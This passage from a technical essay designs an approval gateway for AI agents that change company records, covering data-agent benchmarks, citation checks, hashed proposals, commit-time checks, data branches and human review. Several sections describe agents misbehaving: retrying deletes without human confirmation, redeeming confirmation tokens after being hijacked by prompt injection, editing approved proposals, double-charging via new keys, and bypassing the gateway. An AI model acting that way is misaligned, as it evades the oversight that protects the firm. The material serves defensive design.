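Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, reached a conclusion that sits awkwardly with the case for semantic layers. They wrote 104 questions whose answers lie scattered across several databases, with mismatched identifiers and facts buried in free text. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, got 57% right on the first try. Removing the descriptions of the tables and the hints about the data lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, depending on the agent. Only 11% of the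 wrong answers came from choosing the wrong data. Most came from a faulty plan or faulty code, as when a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". (A language model sorted the errors, and a human check agreed with it fully on 20 of 30.)

This is probably because definitions help when a word's meaning is unclear, but do little when the data are messy. The governed store therefore has to clean up identifiers and extract values from text before agents query it, instead of leaving each agent to do so during a conversation.

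The most recent of these tests, *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), simulates a food delivery company whose warehouse has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the 210 tasks. Most tasks ask for a forecast or an action such as banning fraudulent accounts, so the score isn't a measure of reading accuracy. The benchmark deliberately leaves out a semantic layer to test whether agents can find their way around the warehouse without one. The result is a good argument against giving an agent the whole warehouse with no further help.

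Some published scores are much higher, but they are hard to interpret because the benchmarks' answer keys contain many errors. By September 2026 the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a widely used benchmark for writing SQL, had reached 96.7%. The audit in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors in 62.8% of that benchmark's published answers, and in 52.8% of those in part of BIRD, another popular benchmark.

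Results also depend on how a company has arranged its tables. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) asked models the same questions about the same data in different layouts. Answers from two layouts agreed 33.85% to 81.6% of the time on average, depending on the model. A company therefore learns most from running its own test. One company, described in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), had its experts write 133 questions with correct queries. The test had to accept alternative answers because 60% of the questions had more than one valid answer.

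### Whether citations support the claims

Even if the gateway returns "30 days" with a correct citation, the agent can write something else in its reply. Researchers measure how well citations support a reply's claims using citation precision and citation recall. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Recall is the share of claims needing support that are fully supported by their citations.

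Suppose the agent tells the buyer that S-114's terms are 30 days, that they have been 30 days since 2023, and that the supplier gives no discount for early payment. It cites version 12 for the first two claims and nothing for the third. Version 12 supports the 30 days but doesn't show when those terms began. One of the two citations supports its claim, so precision is 50%. One of the three claims has full support, so recall is 33%.

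Scores depend on how strict the judge is, and the judge is usually another language model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a claim that needs a citation and has none scores zero on recall. But for precision, a passage passes even if it supports only some of the claim's key points. A passage confirming that S-114 is a supplier with payment terms might pass even if it didn't mention 30 days. *AstaBench* (2025), a test for scientific research agents, asks its judge whether the citations fully support each claim. But when the judge has only a source's title, the source counts as support if the title suggests it is relevant.

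*ReportBench* (2025) found that 78.87% of the cited statements in research reports written by OpenAI Deep Research matched their sources, compared with 72.94% for Gemini Deep Research. The OpenAI reports averaged 88 cited statements, so about 19 per report didn't match. These 2025 products were writing long surveys from the web, which is much harder than copying one field from a supplier record. Comparable rates for company data are hard to find, so a firm has to measure its own.

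Gateway answers are also easier to check. When a citation points to a field, ordinary code can compare the number in the agent's reply with the number in version 12, so a language model needs to judge only the claims that rest on passages. Testing each step separately also helps to find where mistakes arise. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) does this for three multi-agent research systems, sampling up to ten sentences from each agent on each of 20 tasks. In a gateway, the same method would show whether the search found the wrong contract or the agent misread the right one.

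### Correct citations on wrong answers

Even perfect precision and recall show only that the answer matches its source. The source may be the wrong one to use or contain too little information.

In the revenue example, the definition behind the €4.2 million subtracts only discounts, but finance might also subtract returned goods. If so, rerunning the cited query would give the manager the same wrong number for his report to the board. To catch the error, someone has to compare the metric with a figure calculated independently, such as the revenue in last quarter's closed accounts. The gateway should also show the definition in plain words next to the answer, because a manager who reads "after discounts, before returns" may notice the problem himself.

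An outdated source is easier for software to detect. Before it answers, the gateway can compare the version it is about to cite with the latest one in the official store, and check when the copy or index was last loaded. These checks don't help if the official record is out of date, as S-114's is until someone commits the new terms. If a proposal to change the field is pending, the gateway can mention it alongside the answer to anyone allowed to see the proposal.

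Omitted records are the hardest to spot because a citation points only to what the system found. A contract search may return the original agreement but not the amendment that replaced it. To check for this, the gateway can fetch every document linked to S-114, sorted by date, rather than only the passages that best match the question. Totals can also omit records. In the revenue query above, the join drops any order whose customer number doesn't match a customer record. Quarantining bad data also removes orders, which can make the total too low. The gateway can compare the number of orders in the period before and after the join, add the number in quarantine to the number dropped, and return the number missing with the answer. If 18,000 orders went into the sum and 400 didn't, the manager needs to know that before he uses the figure.

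## Turning a write request into a proposal

The buyer's second request, to change S-114's payment terms from 30 days to 45, takes longer to settle than her question did. The reviewer didn't see the buyer's conversation with the agent and may not open the request until tomorrow, by which time the supplier record may have changed. The gateway therefore has to store the request in a form that someone outside the conversation can judge and that software can check again before committing the change.

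Some business software already turns changes that people make into proposals. In Dynamics 365, Microsoft's accounting and operations software, a company chooses which supplier fields need approval, such as terms of payment in Logan Consulting's example, and a change to one of them goes through a workflow before it reaches the record. The company also chooses whether to accept changes from a data import without approval, reject them, or turn them into change proposals. A gateway that writes through the import needs the setting for change proposals, or its writes will fail or skip the workflow.

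### The proposal for S-114

The full proposal could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value for S-114 | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 2207 | lets people and agents look it up |
| Target | supplier S-114, payment terms | identifies the one field that would change |
| Old value | 30 days | shows the reviewer the difference |
| New value | 45 days | fixes the result of the change |
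| Base version | record version 12 | reveals later changes to the record |
| Evidence | contract amendment 2, the clause on payment, and a hash of the file | lets the reviewer check the source |
| Reason | "S-114 signed an amendment extending its terms" | explains the request |
| Requester | the buyer's employee number | shows who is responsible |
| Agent | purchasing agent, session 381 | connects the proposal to the access log |
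| Rule applied | supplier data owner must approve; rule version 4 | determines who reviews it |
| Expiry | 17 November 2025 | stops an old request from taking effect |
| Retry key | S-114, payment terms, amendment 2 | stops the gateway from applying a repeated request twice |

The agent provides the target, new value, base version, evidence and reason, and the gateway fills in the rest. It takes the names of the buyer and the agent from the token sent with the call, because an agent could write any name into a text field.

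If the gateway set the base version to the latest one when the request arrived, it would hide any change made since the agent read the data. It can, however, check the version number the agent supplies against its own log of what session 381 read.

Someone could replace the amendment file after the reviewer has read it, so a link to it isn't enough evidence. The proposal therefore includes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its content. If anyone changes even one character, the file no longer matches the hash.

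The rule must be one that applied before the change. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for recording changes to an agent's long-term state, checks permission against the state before the change, so that a proposal cannot grant the permission it needs. Otherwise a single proposal could make the buyer the owner of supplier data and then change S-114's terms under her new authority.

### From draft to commit

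A proposal starts as a draft, which the agent can still correct while the gateway checks that every field is present and valid. Once the agent submits it, its content is frozen and it waits for a reviewer to approve or reject it. If nobody decides by 17 November, it expires. If the agent files a corrected version, that version supersedes it. An approved proposal is committed once it passes a final set of checks. If it fails one, the gateway sends it back to the reviewer or closes it.

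| State | What the gateway tells the agent | What a read of S-114 returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | which fields are missing or invalid | 30 days |
| Waiting | not applied; 2207 awaits review until 17 November | 30 days, with a note that a change is pending |
| Approved | approved, but not yet in effect | 30 days, with the same note |
| Committed | in effect as version 13 | 45 days |
| Rejected | the reviewer's reason | 30 days |
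| Expired | nobody decided in time; read the record again before refiling | 30 days |
| Superseded | the number of the newer proposal | 30 days, with a note if the newer one is pending |

The gateway's reply needs the most care when a proposal is waiting for approval. If the gateway returns only "success", the agent will probably tell the buyer that S-114's terms are now 45 days. In alphaonedev's *The governance gate*, which documents a small open-source project, a write that needs approval returns "pending" and an identifier instead. The agent's session may well end before the reviewer decides, so the gateway also has to notify the buyer directly.

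Until the proposal is approved, later reads should return the official value of 30 days, with a separate note about the pending change. If they return 45 days, another agent may schedule payments on terms that nobody has approved. If they return 30 days without the note, the purchasing agent may conclude that its request failed and file it again. Agents other than the one that filed the proposal should see only that a change is pending, because the reason field is unreviewed text and could contain hostile instructions.

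### Approving the exact content

If the gateway records only that request 2207 was approved, and a fault lets the agent edit the proposal afterwards, the agent can change 45 to 450 and the gateway will commit a value the reviewer never saw. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, describes the same problem in file storage. If the check covers only the destination, an agent can write a different document to the approved location. A request number doesn't prevent this, because it stays the same when the content changes.

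The remedy is to attach the approval to a hash of everything the reviewer relied on: the target, both values, the base version, the evidence and the rule. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) store each approval in a ledger that programs can add to but not alter. Only one program holds the credential for the final action, and it checks the pending action against the approval record before acting.

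Their design also lets a reviewer edit a proposal before approving it. If the agent proposes 45 days but the reviewer sees that the amendment gives 40, she can correct the number and approve. The record then holds separate hashes of the original proposal, her edit and the result, and the final program accepts only the result. An auditor can later see that the agent proposed 45 and the reviewer changed it to 40.

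Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of this design on existing records and artificial workflows. A checker that looks for missing or misplaced approval steps made no mistakes on 999 workflows they generated. In public records of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions, recomputed hashes matched the stored ones in all 252,386 cases where the content was available. These results show that the bookkeeping works, but the researchers didn't compare the design with a live approval system.

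### Checking again at commit

An approval from Monday may no longer be valid on Thursday. Just before it commits 2207, the gateway should check that:

- the content still matches the approved hash;
- the record is still at version 12, or the later changes don't matter;
- the reviewer still has authority over supplier data and isn't the requester;
- the amendment is still the latest one for S-114;
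- 45 days is a value that the field allows;
- the proposal hasn't expired, and no earlier commit has used its retry key.

The gateway has to make these checks and write the new value in a single database transaction. Otherwise another program could change the record between the checks and the write.

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, builds a similar check on optimistic concurrency control, a database method from 1981 in which programs work without locking data and test for conflicts at the end. The service can accept a proposal, return it as stale if something it depended on has changed, or reject it if a check fails. It answers a duplicate proposal with the earlier decision. If the service is unavailable, all proposals wait, and no agent may decide locally.

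Salas would also treat a proposal as stale if the firm has since replaced a model or prompt that the task requires. That makes sense when only software checks the result. But a person checked the 45 days in S-114 against the signed amendment, so a model upgrade is a weak reason to discard her decision.

The two designs differ in which rules they apply if the policy changes while a proposal is waiting. Suppose the firm starts requiring a second approver for payment terms above 40 days while proposal 2207 is waiting. Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when a transaction begins and check the approval against that version, so one approver would be enough. Salas checks against the current policy, so the proposal would go back. Firms often tighten a rule because something went wrong, so the current rule is the safer choice for payment terms, even if a few proposals have to be reviewed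 again.

These checks don't apply to a write that bypasses the gateway. In a small local test by Salas, 18 approved commands produced exactly 18 effects in the outside system. Eight further writes bypassed the gateway using a direct credential. A comparison with the outside system's journal found all eight, but only after they had taken effect.

### Retries and duplicates

If the connection drops after the gateway stores proposal 2207 but before the agent receives the number, the agent tries again. Without a retry key, the reviewer then gets two identical proposals. Applying both would do little harm, because each sets the terms to 45 days. But if each added 15 days instead, S-114 would end up with 60, so a proposal should always contain the final value. Some actions, such as a refund, can't be made safe to repeat this way.

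Clients may also repeat a call when nothing has failed. *Multi Round-Trip Requests (MRTR)*, part of the Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026, describes how a tool can get input from the user. The server returns an incomplete result. The client then collects the input and sends the original call again with the answer attached.

The key has to identify the intended change rather than the attempt, because a new random key for each attempt would make every retry look like a new request. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026), which describes a system that checks workflow steps written by AI, gives an example in which an agent tries to charge a 250.00 hotel deposit twice, changing only the key that the payment provider sees. The system rejects the second charge or sends it for investigation, because it is for the same deposit.

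For the same reason, the gateway should build the key itself, from the target and the evidence. When a call produces a key the gateway already has, the gateway returns the current state of proposal 2207. An agent therefore can't reopen a rejected proposal by repeating the call, though it can file a new one if the buyer finds new evidence. If the key matches but the call gives a different value, such as 60 days, the gateway should return an error and prompt the agent to say whether it means to replace proposal 2207.

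The commit needs its own protection if the gateway also has to update an outside payment system, because that system may make the change and then fail to confirm it. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a key for the commit from the hash of the approval record, so every retry of one approved change carries the same key. The outside system still has to recognise repeated keys, and if it doesn't, someone has to compare the two systems' records after a failure.

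### Two agents change one supplier

The record for another supplier, S-208, is at version 17. The supplier's payment terms are 30 days, and its credit limit, the most it lets the firm owe at once, is €500,000. Two agents read version 17. One proposes raising the credit limit to €600,000, a reviewer approves it, and the record moves to version 18. A reviewer then approves the other agent's proposal, which changes the payment terms to 45 days but still has base version 17.

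The strictest gateway rejects the proposal because the version has changed. This is easy to build and test, but the agent has to read the record again and refile, and the reviewer has to approve the same change twice. If other fields change faster than reviewers respond, the new terms may never be applied.

A gateway that merges by field checks only the payment terms. They are still 30 days in version 18, so it sets them to 45 days and creates version 19 with both changes, which is the right result in this case.

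Suppose the first agent had instead lowered the credit limit to €350,000 after a letter from the supplier. The firm buys €10,000 of goods from S-208 every day and pays each invoice on its due date, so it owes about €300,000 with 30-day terms and about €450,000 with 45-day terms. Either change alone is fine, since €300,000 is below the new limit and €450,000 is below the old one. Together they put the firm €100,000 over its limit, and S-208 may stop deliveries. The two proposals change different fields, so a merge by field commits both. Database engineers call this conflict write skew.

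The gateway could also return the proposal to the reviewer and show her what changed between versions 17 and 18. She can still use the evidence she has already read and only has to decide whether the new credit limit matters.

| Method | Limit rises to €600,000 | Limit falls to €350,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject on any version change | the agent refiles a harmless change | stops the commit, but the refiled proposal may pass if nobody compares the fields |
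| Merge by field | commits both changes correctly | commits a harmful combination |
| Ask the reviewer again | she confirms a harmless change | she sees both changes and can refuse |

The gateway can save her some of this work if the proposal lists what it depends on. In Salas's design, a change to the data makes a proposal stale only if it affects a declared dependency. Chang and Geng's proposals also list assumptions. In one example, an agent proposes a hotel booking on the assumption that a flight is confirmed. The flight has since been cancelled, so the system rejects the booking even though the request is well formed.

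For S-208, the assumption would be a credit limit of at least €450,000. The gateway could then merge automatically if the limit is €600,000 and ask the reviewer if it is €350,000. The firm should declare such dependencies for each field, because an agent that didn't think of the credit limit won't list it. Chang and Geng acknowledge that their system can't detect hazards that its rules omit. If nobody has declared a field's dependencies, the gateway should ask the reviewer again after any change to the record.

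In two small trials by Chang and Geng, four language models submitted 80 proposals, and none led to an invalid commit. In a separate test, the checks reduced throughput by 5.2–6.6% compared with committing directly. This is a small slowdown for a gateway whose proposals wait for human approval anyway.

The gateway also has to record a merge, because the reviewer approved a change to version 17 and the gateway applied it to version 18. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) proposes similar records for code, where a proposal is accepted only if its base is current or has been explicitly moved forward. The gateway should record the move from version 17 to version 18 and the dependencies it checked. This process applies to single records, but changes to many tables at once need a branch, which the next section covers.

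### Approval in memorywire

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) defines a format for this workflow for agents' memory, the facts that an agent saves in one session and looks up in another. Its five operations are remember, recall, forget, merge (which combines duplicates) and expire (which deletes, archives or demotes entries by rule). A person can review remember, forget and merge before they take effect. The reviewer receives the request, the agent's identifier, the differences from the current state and, optionally, a reason. The reply contains the decision, the reviewer's identity and the time.

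A new memory awaiting review sits in the same table as the approved ones, with a special value in its deletion column. Recall skips any row that has a value there, so the agent can't use the memory yet. This works only if every program that reads the table applies the same filter. Many programs read supplier data, including old, forgotten reports, so a separate table for proposals is safer.

Approval is off by default and applies only if the call asks for it or a policy rule matches. An agent that follows hostile text could leave out the request for approval, so a gateway has to decide by rule which calls need it. Munirathinam leaves recall out of review but logs every call. Expire is also left out, which is harder to defend because one call can remove many entries. In three of the five storage adapters, an expire request with an empty rule matches everything, which Munirathinam calls the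 wrong default. The review messages also have no listed fields for a base version, an expiry date or a retry key, so a firm that adopts the format would have to add them.

Munirathinam ran 16 scenarios on each of the five adapters, including one for writes that await approval. Of the 80 runs, 68 passed, none failed, and he skipped 12 because of known limits in the storage products. In a separate test with 100 facts, saving a memory typically took 38 milliseconds. Nobody outside the project has checked these results. The tests show that pending memories stay hidden, but they don't measure how well people make decisions about them. A study of 10 to 20 reviewers is planned, but none have taken part yet.

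### Confirmations that an agent can complete itself

Zscaler, a network security company, has an MCP server that lets agents manage customers' security settings. Its write tools are off until an administrator enables and lists them, and every delete needs a confirmation. Until July 2026, an agent that asked to delete a network segment received a warning and a token. The agent was supposed to show the warning to a person and, if the person agreed, repeat the call with the token. But the server could not check whether anyone had seen the warning.

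An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to forge a token, because the server sends the agent a valid one. An early version of Zscaler's *Write Operations* had claimed that the token prevented prompt injection because an attacker couldn't forge one.

Zscaler's *Release Notes* (2026) corrected the claim with version 0.15.0 on 30 July and described several faults. On clients that couldn't show a prompt, agents had repeated deletes in the same turn without asking anyone, because the warning read like an instruction to retry. A token could also authorise several deletes during its five-minute life, although the documentation called it single-use. The descriptions of 34 tools for creating and updating settings mentioned a confirmation step that they never had.

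The current version of Zscaler's *Write Operations* describes a different default. If the user's client can show a prompt, it asks a person to choose "delete" or "cancel". The client puts the answer in a field the model doesn't write, and if the prompt fails, nothing is deleted. Clients that can't show a prompt still use the token, and Zscaler warns that a hijacked agent can redeem it in the same turn.

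The token still covers the tool's name and every parameter, so an agent can't use a token for segment 123 to delete segment 124. This protects against a changed request, but it isn't evidence that a person agreed to the original one. A gateway also needs that evidence, so its approval record has to come from a reviewer's own login, on a page that the agent can't operate.

S-114 still needs a reviewer even after the prompt, because the person answering at the client is the buyer who asked for the change, and the two-person rule requires someone else to approve the new terms. Her answer is a useful check before the draft goes to review, since it can catch an agent that misunderstood her or is acting on hostile text.

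Staging alone doesn't provide that second person either. In Zscaler's internet security product, changes take effect only after a call to an activation tool. But Zscaler's example of a typical setup gives the agent both the change tools and the activation tool, so the agent can stage a change and activate it in the next call. A firm that wants a person to review staged changes has to keep the activation tool off the agent's list of tools.

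## Staging large changes on a branch of the data

Suppose the manufacturing firm has a new standard contract, and the purchasing agent has to move 6,000 suppliers from 30-day to 45-day terms for invoices dated from 1 December. Proposal 2207 changed one field, which a reviewer could compare with one amendment. Filing this request the same way would take 6,000 proposals. If the reviewers get through only half of them by Friday, the firm will have an unintended mix of old and new terms over the weekend.

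Two other tables depend on the supplier table. A payment schedule holds the expected due date of every order, and a cash forecast adds up what the firm owes each month. The firm expects invoices of €1 million a day from these suppliers, so the change cuts the amount due in January from €31 million to €17 million. The field-by-field proposals wouldn't show this drop, because the new totals don't exist until software has recalculated both tables. A single proposal containing an SQL statement would be short, but the reviewer would have to approve it without seeing its result.

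A branch lets the reviewer see the result of a change before she approves it. The agent changes all 6,000 rows in an isolated version of the data and recalculates the other two tables there, and the firm's checks run on all three. Everyone else keeps reading the official data. The gateway merges the branch in one step if the reviewer approves it and deletes it if she rejects it.

### How GitLake builds a branch

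Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GitLake*, describe the version-control layer of Bauplan, a commercial data platform. Bauplan keeps its tables as files in cloud storage, with a catalogue that records which files make up each table. GitLake adds operations that programmers know from Git, the standard version-control system for code:

- A snapshot is one state of one table, recorded by Apache Iceberg as in AWS's design.
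- A commit lists the current snapshot of every table in the store. It also has an identifier and a pointer to the previous commit.
- A branch is a name that points to a commit. Creating one copies no data. Each write on the branch adds a commit and moves the pointer. The official data are a branch called main.
- A merge adds a commit to main that contains the branch's new snapshots. It changes only the catalogue, so readers get all the new tables or none of them, however large the tables are.
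- A revert returns a table to its state in an earlier commit, even if an agent has deleted the table.

In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, Tagliabue and Greco (2025) add a requirement that a person look at the branch, which they enforce by denying the agent permission to merge into main. The data's owner also writes a verifier, a function that inspects a branch and returns true or false, and only branches that pass may merge. In their demonstration, which was a proof of concept and not a benchmark, agents tried to repair a broken data pipeline. Weaker models such as GPT-5-mini failed but did not disrupt the platform.

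### A run that fails halfway

GitLake's main example has three tables, called Parent, Child and Grandchild. Child is calculated from Parent, and Grandchild from Child. In the purchasing example, these are the supplier terms, the payment schedule and the cash forecast. The first run updates all three. The second run writes a new Parent and then crashes.

| Moment | Main, if runs write to it directly | Main, if each run uses a temporary branch |
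| --- | --- | --- |
| After run 1 | Parent 1, Child 1, Grandchild 1 | Parent 1, Child 1, Grandchild 1 |
| After run 2 crashes | Parent 2, Child 1, Grandchild 1 | Parent 1, Child 1, Grandchild 1 |
| After a successful repeat | Parent 2, Child 2, Grandchild 2 | Parent 2, Child 2, Grandchild 2 |

In the middle row, direct writing leaves one new table beside two old ones. Each table is valid by itself, so checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong. But the supplier records give 45 days while the forecast still has €31 million due in January, so the treasurer may borrow money the firm doesn't need.

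Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, a companion paper, set out the remedy, which Bauplan applies automatically to every run:

1. Create a temporary branch from the target branch.
2. Write all the new tables there.
3. Run the data tests on the temporary branch.
4. If nothing has failed, merge it into the target branch and delete it.

After a failure, the temporary branch stays open so an engineer can query the half-finished tables. The procedure adds some work to each run. This hardly matters for a job that rewrites whole tables, but the paper describes the procedure as less suitable for frequent small updates. A firm would therefore still use ordinary proposals to change single records such as S-114.

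### The flaw in the formal model

The open branch causes a problem of its own. Sheng and colleagues described the rules for commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a language for modelling systems, and used its software to search for sequences of permitted steps that end in an inconsistent state. It found one, which would look like this in the purchasing example:

1. A run writes the new supplier terms to its temporary branch and fails before it updates the payment schedule.
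2. An agent creates its own branch from the failed one and adds an unrelated table of supplier ratings.
3. The agent's work succeeds, and its branch merges into main.
4. Main now has the new supplier terms beside the old schedule and forecast.

Hiding failed branches, as ordinary databases do, would prevent this, but it would also keep engineers from reusing the finished work in them. If only the code for the payment schedule was wrong, an engineer with access to the failed branch could fix the code and continue from the finished supplier table instead of recalculating everything. The paper leaves the choice open.

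A gateway can be stricter than a general data platform. It could let people query a failed branch but refuse to merge any work descended from it until a later run has rebuilt all the dependent tables. It should also show the reviewer every table that differs from main, including those the agent didn't touch. A reviewer who opens a proposal about supplier ratings and finds 6,000 changed payment terms will know something is wrong.

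### What the production figures cover

Bauplan's production traces show hundreds of thousands of new branches a week, 95% of which took about 80 milliseconds or less to create. Sheng and colleagues report an average of ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts. Three of the six authors work at Bauplan, so the company is reporting on its own system. The volume is unclear, because the same paper gives hundreds of thousands as the total number of branches so far, which is hard to reconcile with the weekly figure, while the companion paper gives millions. The speed is easier to believe, because creating a branch only adds a pointer.

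Bauplan's *Branching workflows* states that customers can change data only by running code. Two branches therefore conflict only when people or agents change the same code at about the same time, which is rare.

Clerks edit supplier records by hand all day. One may correct a phone number for S-114 while an agent changes the terms of S-208 on a branch. Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Git4Data* that systems that version whole tables or files, such as Iceberg and lakeFS, treat such edits as a conflict even though they change different rows. GitLake's commits also record one snapshot per table, so a firm that kept its supplier table in GitLake could see far more than ten conflicts per 100,000 merges.

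Work can be lost even when the count is low. In an example from Bauplan's *Conflict Management*, user A merges a table into main. User B then creates a branch, writes a different table under the same name and merges it. Both merges succeed, and B's table replaces A's without warning. A can recover the old table from the history, but only after noticing it's gone. Bauplan recommends separate namespaces, which work like folders, and a single reviewed path for all writes to main.

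### Dolt and the temporary copy

Dolt, an SQL database with built-in branches, is a better fit for records that people edit by hand. It matches rows by their primary key, such as the supplier number. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, two branches conflict only if they change the same cell to different values. DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) shows that a merge therefore keeps both edits when they change different columns of the same row. Dolt can also list conflicts before merging (DoltHub, *Previewing Merge Conflicts*, 2025), so a reviewer could see them alongside the proposal.

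Merging by cell again allows changes that are harmless alone but dangerous together, like the longer payment terms and lower credit limit in S-208. Gou and colleagues list such combinations as an unsolved problem for merging. Dolt reports a merge that breaks a constraint (a rule stored in the database), but only if someone has written that rule. The gateway should bring main's latest changes into the branch, rerun the checks on the combined data, and merge only if main hasn't changed in the meantime.

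Gou and colleagues built a similar system inside the database MatrixOne. When rows conflict, whoever starts the merge can choose to stop it, keep the target's version, or replace that version with the branch's. A gateway should always stop the merge, because the other two options discard someone's change without anyone reviewing the conflict.

These databases differ greatly in speed. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) found that Dolt created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon, which Replit uses, read data at nearly normal speed but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. No system finished all five test workloads within two hours. One workload had 1,000 workers, each with its own branch, whereas a gateway may need only one branch per large proposal.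 That is closer to what *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) says these databases were designed for, which is a few long-lived branches made by people.

Neon can't list the rows that differ between two branches or merge one branch into another. Its branches serve as temporary copies for testing. In a guide by Neon, Claude Code adds a column to a table on a temporary branch, checks that it worked, and asks the user whether to apply the change to production. If the user agrees, the same change runs there.

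This suits a change to a table's structure, since adding a column has much the same effect on any copy. It is riskier for the change to the 6,000 suppliers. If a clerk adds 40 suppliers with 30-day terms after the test, the production run may also change those, which the reviewer never saw.

Bauplan's documentation offers both approaches. The last row of the table lists what each would require of a gateway that ties approval to exact content.

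| | Merge the branch's data | Run the approved code again on main |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What becomes official | the tables the reviewer saw | tables calculated from the latest data |
| Main risk | the source data have changed since | the result differs from what she saw |
| Computation | once | twice |
| What the approval must cover | the identifier of the branch's last commit | the code, the checks and limits on the result, such as the number of rows |

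Merging the data is safer for the supplier terms because the reviewer approved a particular list of suppliers, but recalculating is usually better for the cash forecast.

### What the reviewer should see

Nobody can read 6,000 rows with care, and Sheng and colleagues expect checking to become the bottleneck as agents produce more branches. The reviewer needs a page that describes the change as a whole. For the supplier branch, it might look like this, with invented values:

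| Part | What the page shows |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | the commit where the branch began, its last commit, and three supplier records that have changed on main since |
| Row counts | 6,000 suppliers changed, none added, none removed |
| Columns | only "payment terms" differs in the supplier table |
| Samples | old and new values for 20 random suppliers and the 20 largest |
| Checks | 14 passed; 1 failed: 60 suppliers have not signed the new contract |
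| Affected reports | January cash forecast falls from €31 million to €17 million |

The row counts show whether an update changed too many suppliers or deleted some, but they can look right when the contents are wrong. Bauplan's documentation warns of subtle changes, such as a column changing type, that leave the table with the expected number of rows but break a program that reads it later.

Samples help the reviewer understand the change, but they are a poor way to find rare errors. The 60 unsigned suppliers are 1% of the total, so a random sample of 20 has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all of them. She would need to read about 300 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A check that compares every changed supplier with the list of signed contracts finds all 60.

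*Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a script for testing coding agents on Bauplan that is a good model for such checks. The script confirms that the new table has the required columns, recalculates the expected result from the source data and compares it with the table. A separate check confirms that main hasn't changed. The data's owner should write the checks, because an agent that misunderstood the task would probably repeat the mistake in its own checks.

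The gateway can list the affected reports by searching its lineage records for figures that draw on the changed tables. The January forecast may be the most useful line on the page, because a finance manager who couldn't judge 6,000 payment terms can tell whether a €14 million drop makes sense.

The reviewer sees the failed check and sends the branch back. The agent restores the 60 suppliers to 30 days and recalculates the other tables, and then she reviews the new commit.

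### Undoing a merge

If the firm finds a mistake after the merge, reverting the whole supplier table to last week's snapshot would fix it but also erase every approved change since then, including a supplier's new bank details.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this problem on text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but destroyed what a colleague had written later. A three-way merge, which also used the colleague's version, kept later changes in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits unresolved. For the supplier table, the equivalent is a new branch that resets only the wrong payment terms and leaves everything else as it is now. Bauplan also recommends repairing bad data on a branch and merging once, though its procedure assumes that nobody else writes to the table in the meantime.

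### Emails and payments

A branch isolates only data. If the agent's script also emails 6,000 suppliers about their new terms, the reviewer can't unsend the emails by rejecting the branch an hour later. Code that runs on a branch should therefore have no access to email or payment systems. It can instead write the messages to a table on the branch for the reviewer to read, and a separate program can send them after the merge. *Cordon* (2026) proposes a general version for agents, in which the system holds back a task's irreversible actions until it has validated the whole task.

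Some approved messages and payments will still be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a previous state exactly: a complete record of it exists, whoever acted can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Sent emails and payments both fail the third condition. A payment also fails the second, because the firm needs the supplier or the bank to return the money.

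At best, the firm can take a compensating action, which offsets the first one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. If an agent places an order and pays a deposit, and the supplier then can't deliver, the system asks for the deposit back and cancels the order. The refund may take weeks, and the supplier may keep part of it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the harm isn't necessarily limited just because a refund exists. If the reviewer had missed the 60 unsigned suppliers, the firm would have paid them 15 days late. It could have added interest, but that wouldn't have helped a small supplier that had already missed its payroll.

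When the gateway carries out an action, it should also prepare for compensation. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves each step's inputs and outputs so that it can reverse the step later. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the inputs for the reversing call, since the model can invent them. For a refund, ordinary code can instead copy the payment number and amount from the log.

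*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a list of signed contracts later proves wrong, the firm can find each email and payment that relied on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back a change.

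## Reviewing proposals so that approval means something

Hashes and branches ensure that the gateway commits exactly what the reviewer approved, but they don't help if she approved S-114's new terms without opening the amendment. People often accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, and did so long before AI agents existed.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) reviews research, much of it from aviation, on two problems. Complacency is when people stop monitoring a system that is usually right, especially when other work competes for their attention. Automation bias is when people follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system didn't report it. Both affected experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so a firm can't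 rely on telling its reviewers to be careful.

### How often people notice a wrong action

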